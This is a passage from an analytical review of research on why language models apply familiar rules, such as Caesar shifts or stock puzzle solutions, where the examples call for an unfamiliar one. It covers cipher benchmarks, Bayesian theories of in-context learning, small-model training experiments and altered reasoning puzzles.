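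Cheng, Yang and colleagues used a more open cipher prompt, which asked the model to "deduce the encryption system" without naming one. GPT-4 still wrote a correct function for a Caesar cipher, but the shift in their example is 3 ("Journey" becomes "Mrxuqhb"), one of the three most common shifts. The other two ciphers were Morse code and sorting a word's letters alphabetically. None of the three tests whether a model would find a rare cipher such as Atbash.

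### What a description of the cipher changes

*CipherBank* offers a wider comparison because it tested nine ciphers both with and without a description of the method. The texts are invented private records, such as passport details and police reports, and average 134 characters. The table shows the share of texts that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, decoded exactly from three examples.

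| Cipher | What it does | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 with description | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Shifts each letter 13 places | 73.3% | 88.4% | 83.2% | 92.8% |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 58.8% | 86.5% | 75.2% | 82.1% |
| Polybius | Replaces letters with positions in a grid | 44.3% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 78.2% |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts that follow a keyword | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
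| Reverse | Writes the text backward | 10.7% | 47.0% | 63.9% | 79.4% |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters in the text | 0.4% | 75.0% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| DualAvgCode | Replaces each letter with its two neighbours (e becomes df) | 24.1% | 73.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| ParityShift | Swaps neighbouring letters of the alphabet (b and c, d and e) | 13.0% | 74.4% | 58.2% | 62.0% |
| WordShift | Moves the first three characters of a word to its end | 8.4% | 1.5% | 39.1% | 44.9% |

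Descriptions raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 26% to 58% but Claude's only from 45% to 50%. Claude may have gained little because it had already found the rule. This seems to fit Claude better than the benchmark paper's explanation, which is that chat models rely on surface patterns and so make little use of guidance. Without help, Claude decoded 58% of the texts in ParityShift, a cipher the team invented for the benchmark. Few of its SwapPairs answers were exactly right, but they were on average 93% similar to the correct text, counted in single-character edits. Claude's remaining errors must have been largely in applying the rule.

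DeepSeek-R1's gains on SwapPairs and ParityShift are so large that they must come from better knowledge of the rule. Without a description, about half of its failures on ParityShift barely resembled the correct text. Yet it did far better on Atbash, which also swaps the letters of the alphabet in 13 pairs. Part of its success on Atbash may therefore come from recognising a known cipher, although ParityShift is also more complicated.

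The gain from a description is an inexact measure of how often a model had missed the rule. On Atbash, DeepSeek-R1 improved by 28 points, even though none of its earlier failures looked like the result of a wrong rule. Once given the method, it may have used more of its reasoning to check details, or it may have been less likely to reword the text. Descriptions can also be incomplete. The Vigenère description leaves out the keyword, so the models still had to find it, and almost none did.

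The WordShift description is misleading because it describes the method as a Caesar cipher applied to each word. Most readers would expect this to shift letters along the alphabet, but in the examples the letters only change places. With this description, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from about 22 correct texts to 4. It may have followed the familiar name instead of the examples, which would be pattern overfitting caused by the prompt. However, Claude improved slightly with the same description, and the benchmark does not report which rules the models used.

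### Plausible text in place of the exact decoding

*CipherBank* sorts wrong answers into six categories. Three are for missing or extra characters, texts that are right except for a name, and errors that fit no other category. A fourth, "reasoning failure", is for answers that bear little resemblance to the correct text, which could result from either a wrong rule or a badly applied one. The other two are more revealing because the model writes something sensible that the cipher text does not support.

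In "semantic inference", the model replaces part of the text with a plausible alternative. For a record about a sergeant in a homicide department, one model wrote that the person was a manager in finance. Semantic inference accounts for 16% of DeepSeek-V3's failures on rot-13. In "reorganization", which accounts for 30% of DeepSeek-R1's failures on Atbash, the model keeps the meaning but changes the sentence. One answer turned "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" into a list with the headings "Name", "Nationality" and "Address", which the model could not have produced by decoding one letter at a time. It may have copied the format from the worked examples in the prompt, which were lists of this kind.

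Such an answer usually shows that the model had found enough of the rule to understand the text. The fault therefore lies in applying the rule. It isn't pattern overfitting as defined here, because the model replaced the correct sentence with a familiar one without switching to a different rule. Models often fail on names for the same reason. The letters of "Ledia" are no harder to decode than those of "resides", but the rest of the sentence gives little help in guessing the name. Names account for 56% of DeepSeek-V3's failures on rot-13 and 79% of Claude's on Atbash.

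The benchmark's team tested this reliance on context by adding misspellings and odd punctuation to 40 predictable texts. Li and colleagues had used wrong examples, but this noise was in the text to be decoded, so the cipher was unchanged. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Atbash fell from 77.5% to 23%, and GPT-4o's on rot-13 fell from 49.5% to 5.5%. Both models had evidently been filling in some of the text from context.

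Simple slips also add up over a long text. The benchmark's short texts average 70 characters and its long ones 182, or 2.6 times as many. On Atbash, o1-mini decoded 83% of the short texts. If slips were equally likely at every character, it would decode 0.83²·⁶, or about 61%, of the long ones, and it decoded 57%. The same calculation predicts 42% for DeepSeek-R1, which decoded 49%. A constant rate of slips thus explains most of the drop for these two models. Claude did equally well on both lengths, so its errors depended less on length.

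### A correct table and a wrong text

The clearest failures to apply a rule come from the Caesar benchmark by Musawi and Lu, which always gave the shift. In one version, GPT-4o had to write a lookup table for the alphabet and then the encoded or decoded text. Nearly all of its tables were correctly formatted, and all of those had the right entries. The model then only had to replace each letter with its entry in the table, which required no counting or arithmetic.

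GPT-4o still got very few of the texts right, except for English texts at the common shift of 3, where it scored 80%. At a shift of 6, it was correct on 10% of the English texts and none of the nonsense ones, and at a shift of 9, on 2% of each. With an open prompt, GPT-4o sometimes wrote out every letter correctly and then gave a wrong final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues had seen the reverse in GPT-4, which often reached the right answer after faulty working. In these cases, neither model simply copied its final text from the steps it had written.

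Mistakes on English were also larger. At a shift of 9, GPT-4o's errors amounted to 55% of the characters in English texts and 43% in nonsense. This could be because the model substitutes plausible English words, and a wrong word usually differs from the right one in several letters.

Errors of this kind would not have lowered the scores in Li and colleagues' main experiment, because a working program with a correct table would have been enough.

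### How much can tokens explain?

A common objection is that cipher tests mostly measure how well models handle letters, because models read tokens. This could explain why GPT-4o wrote a correct table and then failed to use it. The table lists single letters, but the text to be decoded may arrive in pieces of two or three letters, which the model must first split correctly. The objection also fits the result that GPT-4 did almost perfectly when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers.

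Tokens may also affect which evidence a model looks at. In the failed Atbash answer, all eight letters the model measured were the first in their words, the position that models spell most reliably. But it read all eight replacements correctly, and they were enough to rule out every shift, so trouble reading letters does not explain its wrong conclusion.

The gap between Caesar and Atbash is harder to explain by tokenization, because both ciphers turn ordinary words into strings that look like gibberish, and a model should have similar trouble reading either. The arithmetic failures don't involve letters. In the base-9 answer, the model read every number and added every pair correctly before it proposed the wrong rule.

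Undoing SwapPairs requires exact control over the order of characters, which should be especially difficult for a model that reads in tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still went from 0.4% to 75% once it had a description of the rule, so its main obstacle had been finding that rule. GPT-4o rose only from 0.8% to 8% with the same description, so its larger problem may well have been trouble with letters.

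## How does training lead a model to prefer rules it already knows?

The conflicting base-9 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o suggest that a model can be able to apply a rule and still not apply it, so an explanation of pattern overfitting has to include how training affects which rule the model applies.

When a model selects a rule based on examples in a prompt, its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. The examples affect the answer only as part of the model's input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they disagree about how much of it is really learning.

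### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Examples in a prompt can show a model which task from its training to carry out (task recognition) or teach it a mapping it did not have before (task learning). *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by changing the labels in 16 text classification datasets, such as reviews labeled positive or negative.

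| Version | Labels in the examples | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Real labels, assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, with no instructions | Mainly learning |

With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 5 to 10 percentage points after eight examples. Larger models and more examples barely improved on this. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest models did much better with abstract labels once they had 32 examples.

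Pan and colleagues define task recognition as using the inputs and outputs but ignoring which output belongs to which input. Ordinary words on one side and gibberish on the other would suggest a cipher, and the Caesar cipher is the best-known kind. But in the failed "chiro" answer, the model also used the pairing to measure shifts, so it seems to have recognised a family of rules and then used the pairs to look for a key within it.

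The line between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that models may handle abstract labels by mapping them to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

Recognizing familiar rules and learning new ones may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete. Models were worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. This correlation does not prove that a tendency to recognize familiar rules prevents a model from learning new ones.

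### Weighing rules by fit and familiarity

Bayes' rule gives the account a more exact form:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule).

P(rule) is the prior, which training would set, and P(examples | rule) measures how well the rule fits the examples. Suppose a model gives Atbash a prior of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among the 25 shifts, or 3.96% each. As before, each enciphered letter has a 10% chance of being wrong. The first two letters of "chiro" then give the following.

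| | Shift by 21 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.0396 | 0.01 |
| Probability of c becoming x | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of h becoming s | 0.004 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.00014 | 0.0081 |

The shift by 21 starts out about four times as likely as Atbash and is still ahead after the first letter. After the second, Atbash is 57 times as likely as the shift. A low prior delays the right answer only briefly, but a prior of zero rules it out however many examples there are, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

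Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained how predicting text could teach a model to reason this way. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict its next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. The same skill helps with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continued with "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. A model's prediction is then an average over concepts, written here as a sum:

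p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one includes the factor exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, this factor shrinks toward zero and the right concept outweighs the wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model of language, provided each example gives enough information about the concept to outweigh the effect of the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

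The proof assumes that the right concept is among those in training and that its prior is above zero. If Atbash meets both conditions, the theory predicts that a model will find it given enough examples. A persistent failure is therefore evidence against the theory, or at least against one of its assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the model has learned its training text perfectly. A model can weigh Atbash properly only if it can predict that Atbash turns c into x. If it had learned the rule so poorly that it predicted the letters no better than chance, the shift by 21 would fit the "chiro" problem about a thousand times better. Such a model might still be able to write a correct Atbash program if it tried. Nobody has measured how well the tested models predict Atbash letters, so this is only a possible explanation.

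Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as a source of expert priors, summarises work on both sides. Some of that work found that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a learner's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. A Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the data does not matter. The threshold experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues also counts against a purely Bayesian account.

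### How varied does training have to be?

If the right rule was never in training, a Bayesian learner with a prior limited to its training rules cannot find it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether real transformers, the type of network behind language models, have the same limit. In their tasks, each input x is a list of eight numbers, and the output is

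y = w · x + noise,

where w is a hidden list of eight weights. The model sees up to 16 inputs, all but the last with their outputs, and has to predict the missing output. Raventós and colleagues varied how many different lists w occurred in training and then tested the models on new ones.

They compared each model with two ideal solvers. One assumes that only the training lists w₁, w₂ and so on exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, with

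weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the amount of noise. Faced with a new task, this solver blends the training tasks that miss by the least, however badly they miss. That is much like choosing the best available shift for Atbash pairs. The other solver uses ridge regression, a standard method that allows for any list of weights.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first solver, doing very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training longer on the same tasks made the model rely on them more, while above it, longer training brought the model closer to ridge regression.

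The models that could solve new tasks did slightly worse on the training tasks than the first solver. Raventós and colleagues therefore conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

The threshold does not carry over to ciphers. It rose with the length of the lists and the size of the model, and fell with a heavier penalty on large parameters. Every training task was equally common, so the experiment shows only the effect of variety, whereas the comparison between shifts and Atbash also involves frequency.

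### A small model trained only on ciphers

In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) ran a test much closer to the cipher problems. They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters from scratch, with the 26 letters as the only tokens, so splitting words into tokens could not cause errors. Each example in a prompt is a cipher letter followed by the plain letter it stands for, and the model has to decode the next cipher letter.

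Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on substitution ciphers, with a new random table in every prompt. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, such tables, so it is very unlikely that any table appeared twice. The model learned to decode with new tables about as well as a program that stores the letter pairs and guesses the rest from letter frequencies. It also did well on random letters, although it needed more examples. Atbash is one of these tables, so the model should have no particular trouble with it, though the researchers did not test it separately.

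A second model learned Vigenère ciphers whose key always had 32 shifts and then repeated. After 32 pairs, when every shift had appeared once, the model decoded everything correctly. With fewer pairs and English text, it clearly beat a program that guessed "e" whenever it had not yet seen the shift.

This early lead apparently came from the model's knowledge of which letters are common in English, not from inferring shifts it had not seen. That knowledge helped it guess the text without revealing the key. On random letters, the model lost most of the lead and did about as well as the "e" program, but it again reached 100% once it had 32 pairs.

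The researchers then changed the length of the key.

| Key length in the test | Pairs needed to reveal the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32, as in training | 32 | 100% after 32 pairs |
| 16 | 16 | High accuracy, but only after 32 pairs |
| 20 | 20 | Near chance, however many pairs |

A model that always reuses the shift from 32 places earlier would produce exactly this pattern. A key of length 16 repeats every 16 places, so the shift 32 places back is the same. With a key of length 20, going back 32 places lands 12 places away in the key, where the shift would match by chance only 1 time in 26.

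In this simple case of pattern overfitting, the model treats a 20-letter key as a 32-letter one, and keeps doing so even as the examples contradict it, because every training key had the same length.

Varied training helped but did not solve the problem. When key lengths in training ranged from 4 to 32, accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with 1,535 pairs. A simple program that tried every key length reached 100% after 32 pairs. Korrapati and colleagues suggest that a larger model or longer training might do better.

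### Do errors reproduce the trained transformation?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, also trained small models from scratch, but to apply named operations to strings such as "APPL". There are two operations: F1 is rot-13, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem names two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

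The models solved every problem that used a combination from training but almost none that used a new one. In one example, the researchers trained a model only on F1 followed by F2, then asked it to apply F1 twice to "HUSP". F1 is rot-13, so applying it twice should give "HUSP" again.

| | After the first step | Second operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | UHFC | F1 | HUSP |
| Model | UHFC | F2 | HFCU |

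The model carried out the first step correctly and then wrote F2, as in every problem it was trained on. The error therefore reproduces a trained transformation, including the name of the operation.

Another test shows how correct answers can hide a model's preference for a familiar rule. Applying F1 and F2 in either order produces the same final string. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the intermediate steps, because they kept using the order from training. When F1 was replaced with string reversal, for which the order does matter, the answers were all wrong too.

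Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a kind of pattern matching that works only near the training data. There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion to large models in general. The "HUSP" model was trained on only one combination, so it could fit its training data perfectly without learning what the labels F1 and F2 mean. This objection is weaker for models trained on three of the four possible combinations, because they had to use the labels in training and still failed on the fourth.

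The researchers also found similar failures in two ordinary language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But they had first fine-tuned both on millions of these short problems, which may have taught the models to ignore skills they already had. LLaMA3-8B solved 8.5% of the new combinations of familiar operations, compared with 0.01% for Qwen3-14B.

The paper's mathematical argument does not close the gap. It shows that the average error in a test is at most

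training error + 2B × Δ + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test data differs from the training data, from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit, so it allows failure without predicting it. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, and no error can be larger than B anyway. For a wholly new combination Δ is 1, so the formula tells us nothing.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial strings lack much of the complexity of language and that nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on. The study is also limited as evidence about pattern overfitting because the problems name the operations, so the models never have to infer a rule from examples. The models' failures show that training can fix a procedure in place, but the models failed at applying operations they were given.

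### Evidence that models do learn new mappings

A random code should be useless to large models if they could only select rules learned in training. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced some of the tokens in ordinary tasks with others. In the reversible version, each token always had the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" throughout. In the irreversible version, the replacement changed at random each time, so there was no code to learn.

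With 20 examples, four models did better on the reversible version in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Two of the other three comparisons showed small losses, and one showed no difference. For Llama 3.1 8B on product reviews, the advantage grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 points with 50. Because the codes were random, the model could not have memorised them in training, so something in the examples must have helped.

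The model may not have learned the cipher itself. To judge a review, it can use the pattern that "today" keeps appearing in positive ones, without connecting "today" to "love". Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not solve the cipher to benefit from it.

They therefore also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with a technique called the logit lens, which reads the numbers in a middle layer as if they were the model's final prediction. As a replacement word recurred, the later layers began to rank it above the original word in places where the original belonged. The irreversible version showed no such trend. This suggests that the model was learning the code, although a word may also rise in rank simply because it keeps recurring.

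The advantage was about the same for Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. Pan and colleagues found that task learning improves with model size, so the two measures probably capture slightly different abilities.

Atbash is a different challenge from a random code, which has no well-known cipher that a model could mistake it for, although the model does have to set aside the usual meanings of the replaced words. The results show that models can learn something new from examples, but not whether they would do so when a familiar cipher seemed to explain the same examples.

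### Ciphers inside the model

*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, by Gross, Kaya and colleagues, tests this more directly by using steering vectors to push a model toward an unfamiliar shift. A steering vector captures the difference between a model's internal numbers on two kinds of text, here enciphered sentences and the same sentences in English. Adding the vector to those numbers while the model writes pushes the output toward enciphered text.

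Vectors made from shifts of 7 and 21 did not reliably make Llama 3.2 3B use those shifts. On cipher requests and word definitions, the model answered mostly in rot-13. On ordinary questions, it also used a shift of 3, other ciphers and other languages. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the shifts it knows best. This resembles pattern overfitting because a familiar shift replaces an unfamiliar one, even though the prompt contains no misleading evidence.

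The count of rot-13 outputs may be too high, because GPT-4o identified the cipher in each output and may tend to label unreadable text as rot-13. Decoding the outputs would be a better check. The vectors may also represent something broader than a shift, because a rot-13 vector made the larger Llama 3.1 8B answer in Swahili, Welsh and Somali, among other languages. With the vectors for shifts of 7 and 21, that model sometimes produced Atbash or reversed text.

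The logit lens gives some idea of where in its layers a model enciphers a word. When Llama 3.1 8B turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32, and the changed characters appeared only in the last two. The other models mostly followed a similar order. The researchers examined only prompts that a model had answered correctly, so Llama's results exclude the Caesar, rot-13 and Atbash ciphers, which it had failed on every prompt. The results also describe how a model applies a rule after the prompt has named it.

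In the same study, GPT-5 answered all 30 Atbash prompts correctly, but these prompts also named the cipher. The test shows that GPT-5 can apply the rule, but not whether it would choose Atbash when given only unlabelled pairs.

Things other than familiarity can also make a shift easy for a model. The blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) reports tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on text whose characters had been shifted along Unicode, the standard numbering of characters across writing systems. When the model had to answer without written reasoning, it decoded the text less well as the shift grew. But it was nearly perfect at a shift of 118,784 places, which turns English letters into Byzantine musical symbols, even though few people can have written English that way. The post suggests that these symbols happen to break into tokens in a regular order, which may make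 the shift easier to undo. The test used only six messages per shift.

### An early choice can settle the strategy

Once a model has written "Caesar cipher", those words influence the rest of its answer. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(opening | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, opening),

where the sum covers all possible openings. If a model opened with a Caesar cipher 60% of the time and never gave it up, it could solve at most 40% of Atbash problems, however strong the later evidence was.

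Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied how training affects such early choices. In one task, a model has to follow a path to a target, starting at a fork. A solver could find the right branch by searching ahead, but the training solutions showed only the successful path, not the search. After training, the models were highly confident at the fork even when they chose the wrong branch. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change their choice. When the training solutions ran backward from the target, which removed the fork, the models became nearly perfect.

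The researchers found something similar in small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger ones. Starting an answer with "Okay" usually led to long reasoning with checks and second thoughts, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. For sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7, the models mostly chose the direct style, and making them start with a word like "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. For questions about capital cities, the direct style worked better, but the models tended to reason at length. Their choice of style was related more to irrelevant words in the question than to the structure of the problem.

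This kind of training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. Starting the answers with different words partly reversed this decline, so the models could still use the other strategies. DeepSeek-R1 likewise solved some Atbash problems in only one of its two runs.

However, Nguyen and colleagues studied styles of reasoning, and a choice between two ciphers may work differently. It is also unknown whether the early mention of a Caesar cipher in the "chiro" answer caused the final choice. Researchers could test this by starting the answer with a neutral sentence, or with one that mentions several kinds of cipher, and comparing how often the model settles on a Caesar cipher.

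### What would connect training to the Atbash failure?

None of these experiments gave a model unlabelled Atbash pairs, so every link to that failure is partly an inference. The best-tested link is that narrow training can make a transformer impose a familiar structure on examples that contradict it, as with the 32-letter keys. The many shift ciphers in web text may have the same effect on a large model, but that is an inference, and such a model has also seen Atbash and much else. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell measured the priors of shifts only relative to one another, so their results don't settle this.

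Researchers could test the effect of frequency by training several copies of a small model, like the one that learned Vigenère ciphers, on shifts mixed with different shares of Atbash, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. They could then show each copy error-free Atbash pairs. An ideal Bayesian solver would rule out every shift after seeing two letters move by different amounts, however rare Atbash had been in training. If the trained models kept using shifts after 20 letters, and did so more often when Atbash had been rarer, frequency alone would be enough to cause the failure. Researchers could then add many other ciphers, keeping the share of Atbash fixed, to test whether variety in training reduces the failure.

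## Does the failure appear outside ciphers, and do people share it?

Most of the evidence so far comes from ciphers and number bases, which are unusual tasks. If models fall back on familiar templates more generally, they should also answer altered versions of well-known problems as if they were the originals. As with ciphers, an error is evidence of this only if the wrong answer would be right for the original problem. Few studies outside ciphers check this, so much of their evidence is weaker than it looks from the accuracy figures.

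### Stock answers to altered puzzles

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) give the clearest cases in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They made small changes to 25 classic puzzles, producing 149 variants with different and often trivial answers.

In the usual version of one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each walks along an edge in a random direction. Each ant has two choices, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely combinations. The ants avoid a head-on collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is

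1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They can't meet head-on, so the answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 and gave the calculation above, both of which are correct for the familiar puzzle.

One of the three answers was explicitly based on reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which changes the puzzle to fit the solution. This is a little like the Atbash answer, in which the examples were blamed for not fitting a shift. But the variant's wording is odd enough that a careful reader might also suspect a mistake.

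The error is harder to excuse in another variant, where a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires, a room with armed shooters and a room with lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they have starved to death. All three models chose the lions, reasoning that the animals would be dead or nearly so. The official answer is the first room because its fires are in fireplaces, though this is disputable. But three days without food does not kill a lion, so the models' reasoning makes sense only for the original riddle.

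Three people graded the answers of six commercial models.

| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

Five small open models scored between 22% and 50%. The best, Qwen 2.5 7B, beat GPT-4o by 20 points, so general ability does not determine which models do well on these variants.

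Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the best models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but give no figures. They also report that recalled solutions and needlessly elaborate answers are the main errors, but they don't count how many errors repeat the original solution. Some clearly don't, such as the answer to a variant in which a man needs exactly four litres of water and already has a jug containing four. He doesn't need to pour anything, but the wrong answer they print is one pour, whereas the classic puzzle takes several. The benchmark therefore contains convincing examples of the failure, but we can't tell from it what share of o3's 60 mistakes were examples of that failure.

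### Errors that are harder to trace

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in which an ordinary rule of thumb leads to the wrong answer. In one, someone must choose whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Walking is usually sensible for such a short distance, but the right answer is to drive because the car has to be returned. Across eight models, accuracy ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Newer models did much better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 70.7% without extended reasoning.

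The questions have no matched originals, and many of the printed ones offer only two options. Anyone who gets the rental question wrong will answer "walk", whether they followed the rule of thumb or guessed. On a single question, a wrong answer that matches the familiar one is therefore weak evidence that the rule of thumb caused the error.

GPT-4o got all five questions wrong in the category that includes the rental car. If all five offered two options, a model that chose at random would do this only 1 time in 32. GPT-4o probably had a systematic bias toward the usual advice. However, Tang built the categories around failures people had already noticed in models, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes occur in everyday use.

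A different approach keeps the wording and changes only the numbers. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. It had no such trouble with control questions, such as how many girls are in the family, where the answer is also M + 1. It could therefore read the numbers, recognise that Alice is a girl and do the addition.

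Accuracy swings from near 0 to near 1 as the numbers in the question change, which doesn't look like the steady use of one wrong rule. A model that followed an obvious familiar template, repeating the number of sisters given in the question, would fail with every pair of numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the wrong answers to the hardest versions cluster on particular numbers, so the errors are not random, but the clustering alone doesn't connect them to another problem. The result shows that the models' grasp of the problem is fragile, which is a broader fault than pattern overfitting.

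In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed robust because it solved nearly all versions of the original problem, but it did badly on a very similar problem that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem was in the model's training data. This is uncertain because they published the problem in May 2024 and the model came out in June.

They did show that exposure can have this effect. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, its accuracy on most versions of that problem rose from near 0 to near 1, but it still did poorly on the related problem. Someone who tested only the original would have concluded that the model had learned to reason about families.

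Reasoning models did better overall, but their scores still fluctuated. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on a set of much harder competition problems.

### An alphabet in a new order

Letter-string puzzles are closer to ciphers. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", because the last letter moves to the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve such analogies. Hodel and West objected that these puzzles might be in its training text. In *Response* (2023), they gave people and GPT-3 puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, which the prompt spelled out in full. The scrambled alphabet starts with x, y, l, k and later contains the sequence n, j, r, q, a.

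In this alphabet k follows l, so "xyl" becomes "xyk". By the same rule, "njr" becomes "njq", because q follows r. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write "njs". Some puzzles replace a letter with the one two places later, which would turn r into a, or into t in the ordinary alphabet.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on analogy puzzles with a scrambled alphabet than on ordinary ones, as Lewis and Mitchell also found. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models have trouble with counting, not with analogies. GPT-4 solved the scrambled puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code to count positions in the alphabet, and did significantly worse without code.

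The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve the analogy, because to use code successfully it had to recognise the relation between the strings and apply it to the new alphabet. A low score without code therefore doesn't show that it lacked this ability.

GPT-4 may have failed without code because it miscounted or because it reverted to the ordinary alphabet. A program prevents both errors by looking up each letter in the list it receives, so the improvement with code does not show which one occurred. Only the wrong answers can distinguish them. "njs" would suggest that the model had used the ordinary alphabet, while "nja" would suggest that it had counted one place too far.

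A later experiment weakens the explanation based on counting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell scrambled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and also used an alphabet of symbols. In a separate check, the GPT models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in these new alphabets. But, as with the similar checks that Wu and colleagues used for number bases, a model that passes can still lose track of the new order in the middle of a puzzle.

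Even if the model answered "njs", the failure would differ somewhat from the "chiro" case. The prompt states the new order, so the model doesn't have to discover it. If it went back to the ordinary alphabet, it would be failing to apply a stated convention.

### Reading one language through another

Enciphered languages come closer to the original failure because the model has to infer something unstated from the text. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters of real languages with other letters from the same alphabet to study how models handle languages they have never seen. To check that GPT-5.1 could not undo the cipher, they asked it to name the underlying language, explain the cipher, decipher the text and translate it.

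The check used 150 texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish, French and Polish. The model never came close to deciphering them. It consistently guessed that the language was English, except with Polish, which it often named correctly. When the text was in an Indian script, the model proposed that someone had mapped English words or letters onto that script.

Some of these texts don't look like English. For instance, "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ", which is full of accents that English hardly uses. But the prompts also gave English meanings for many of the words and example translations into English, so the guess of English may reflect the prompt more than what is common in training text.

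Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these two influences, reported in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language, with translations, then asked a question about its grammar, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns.

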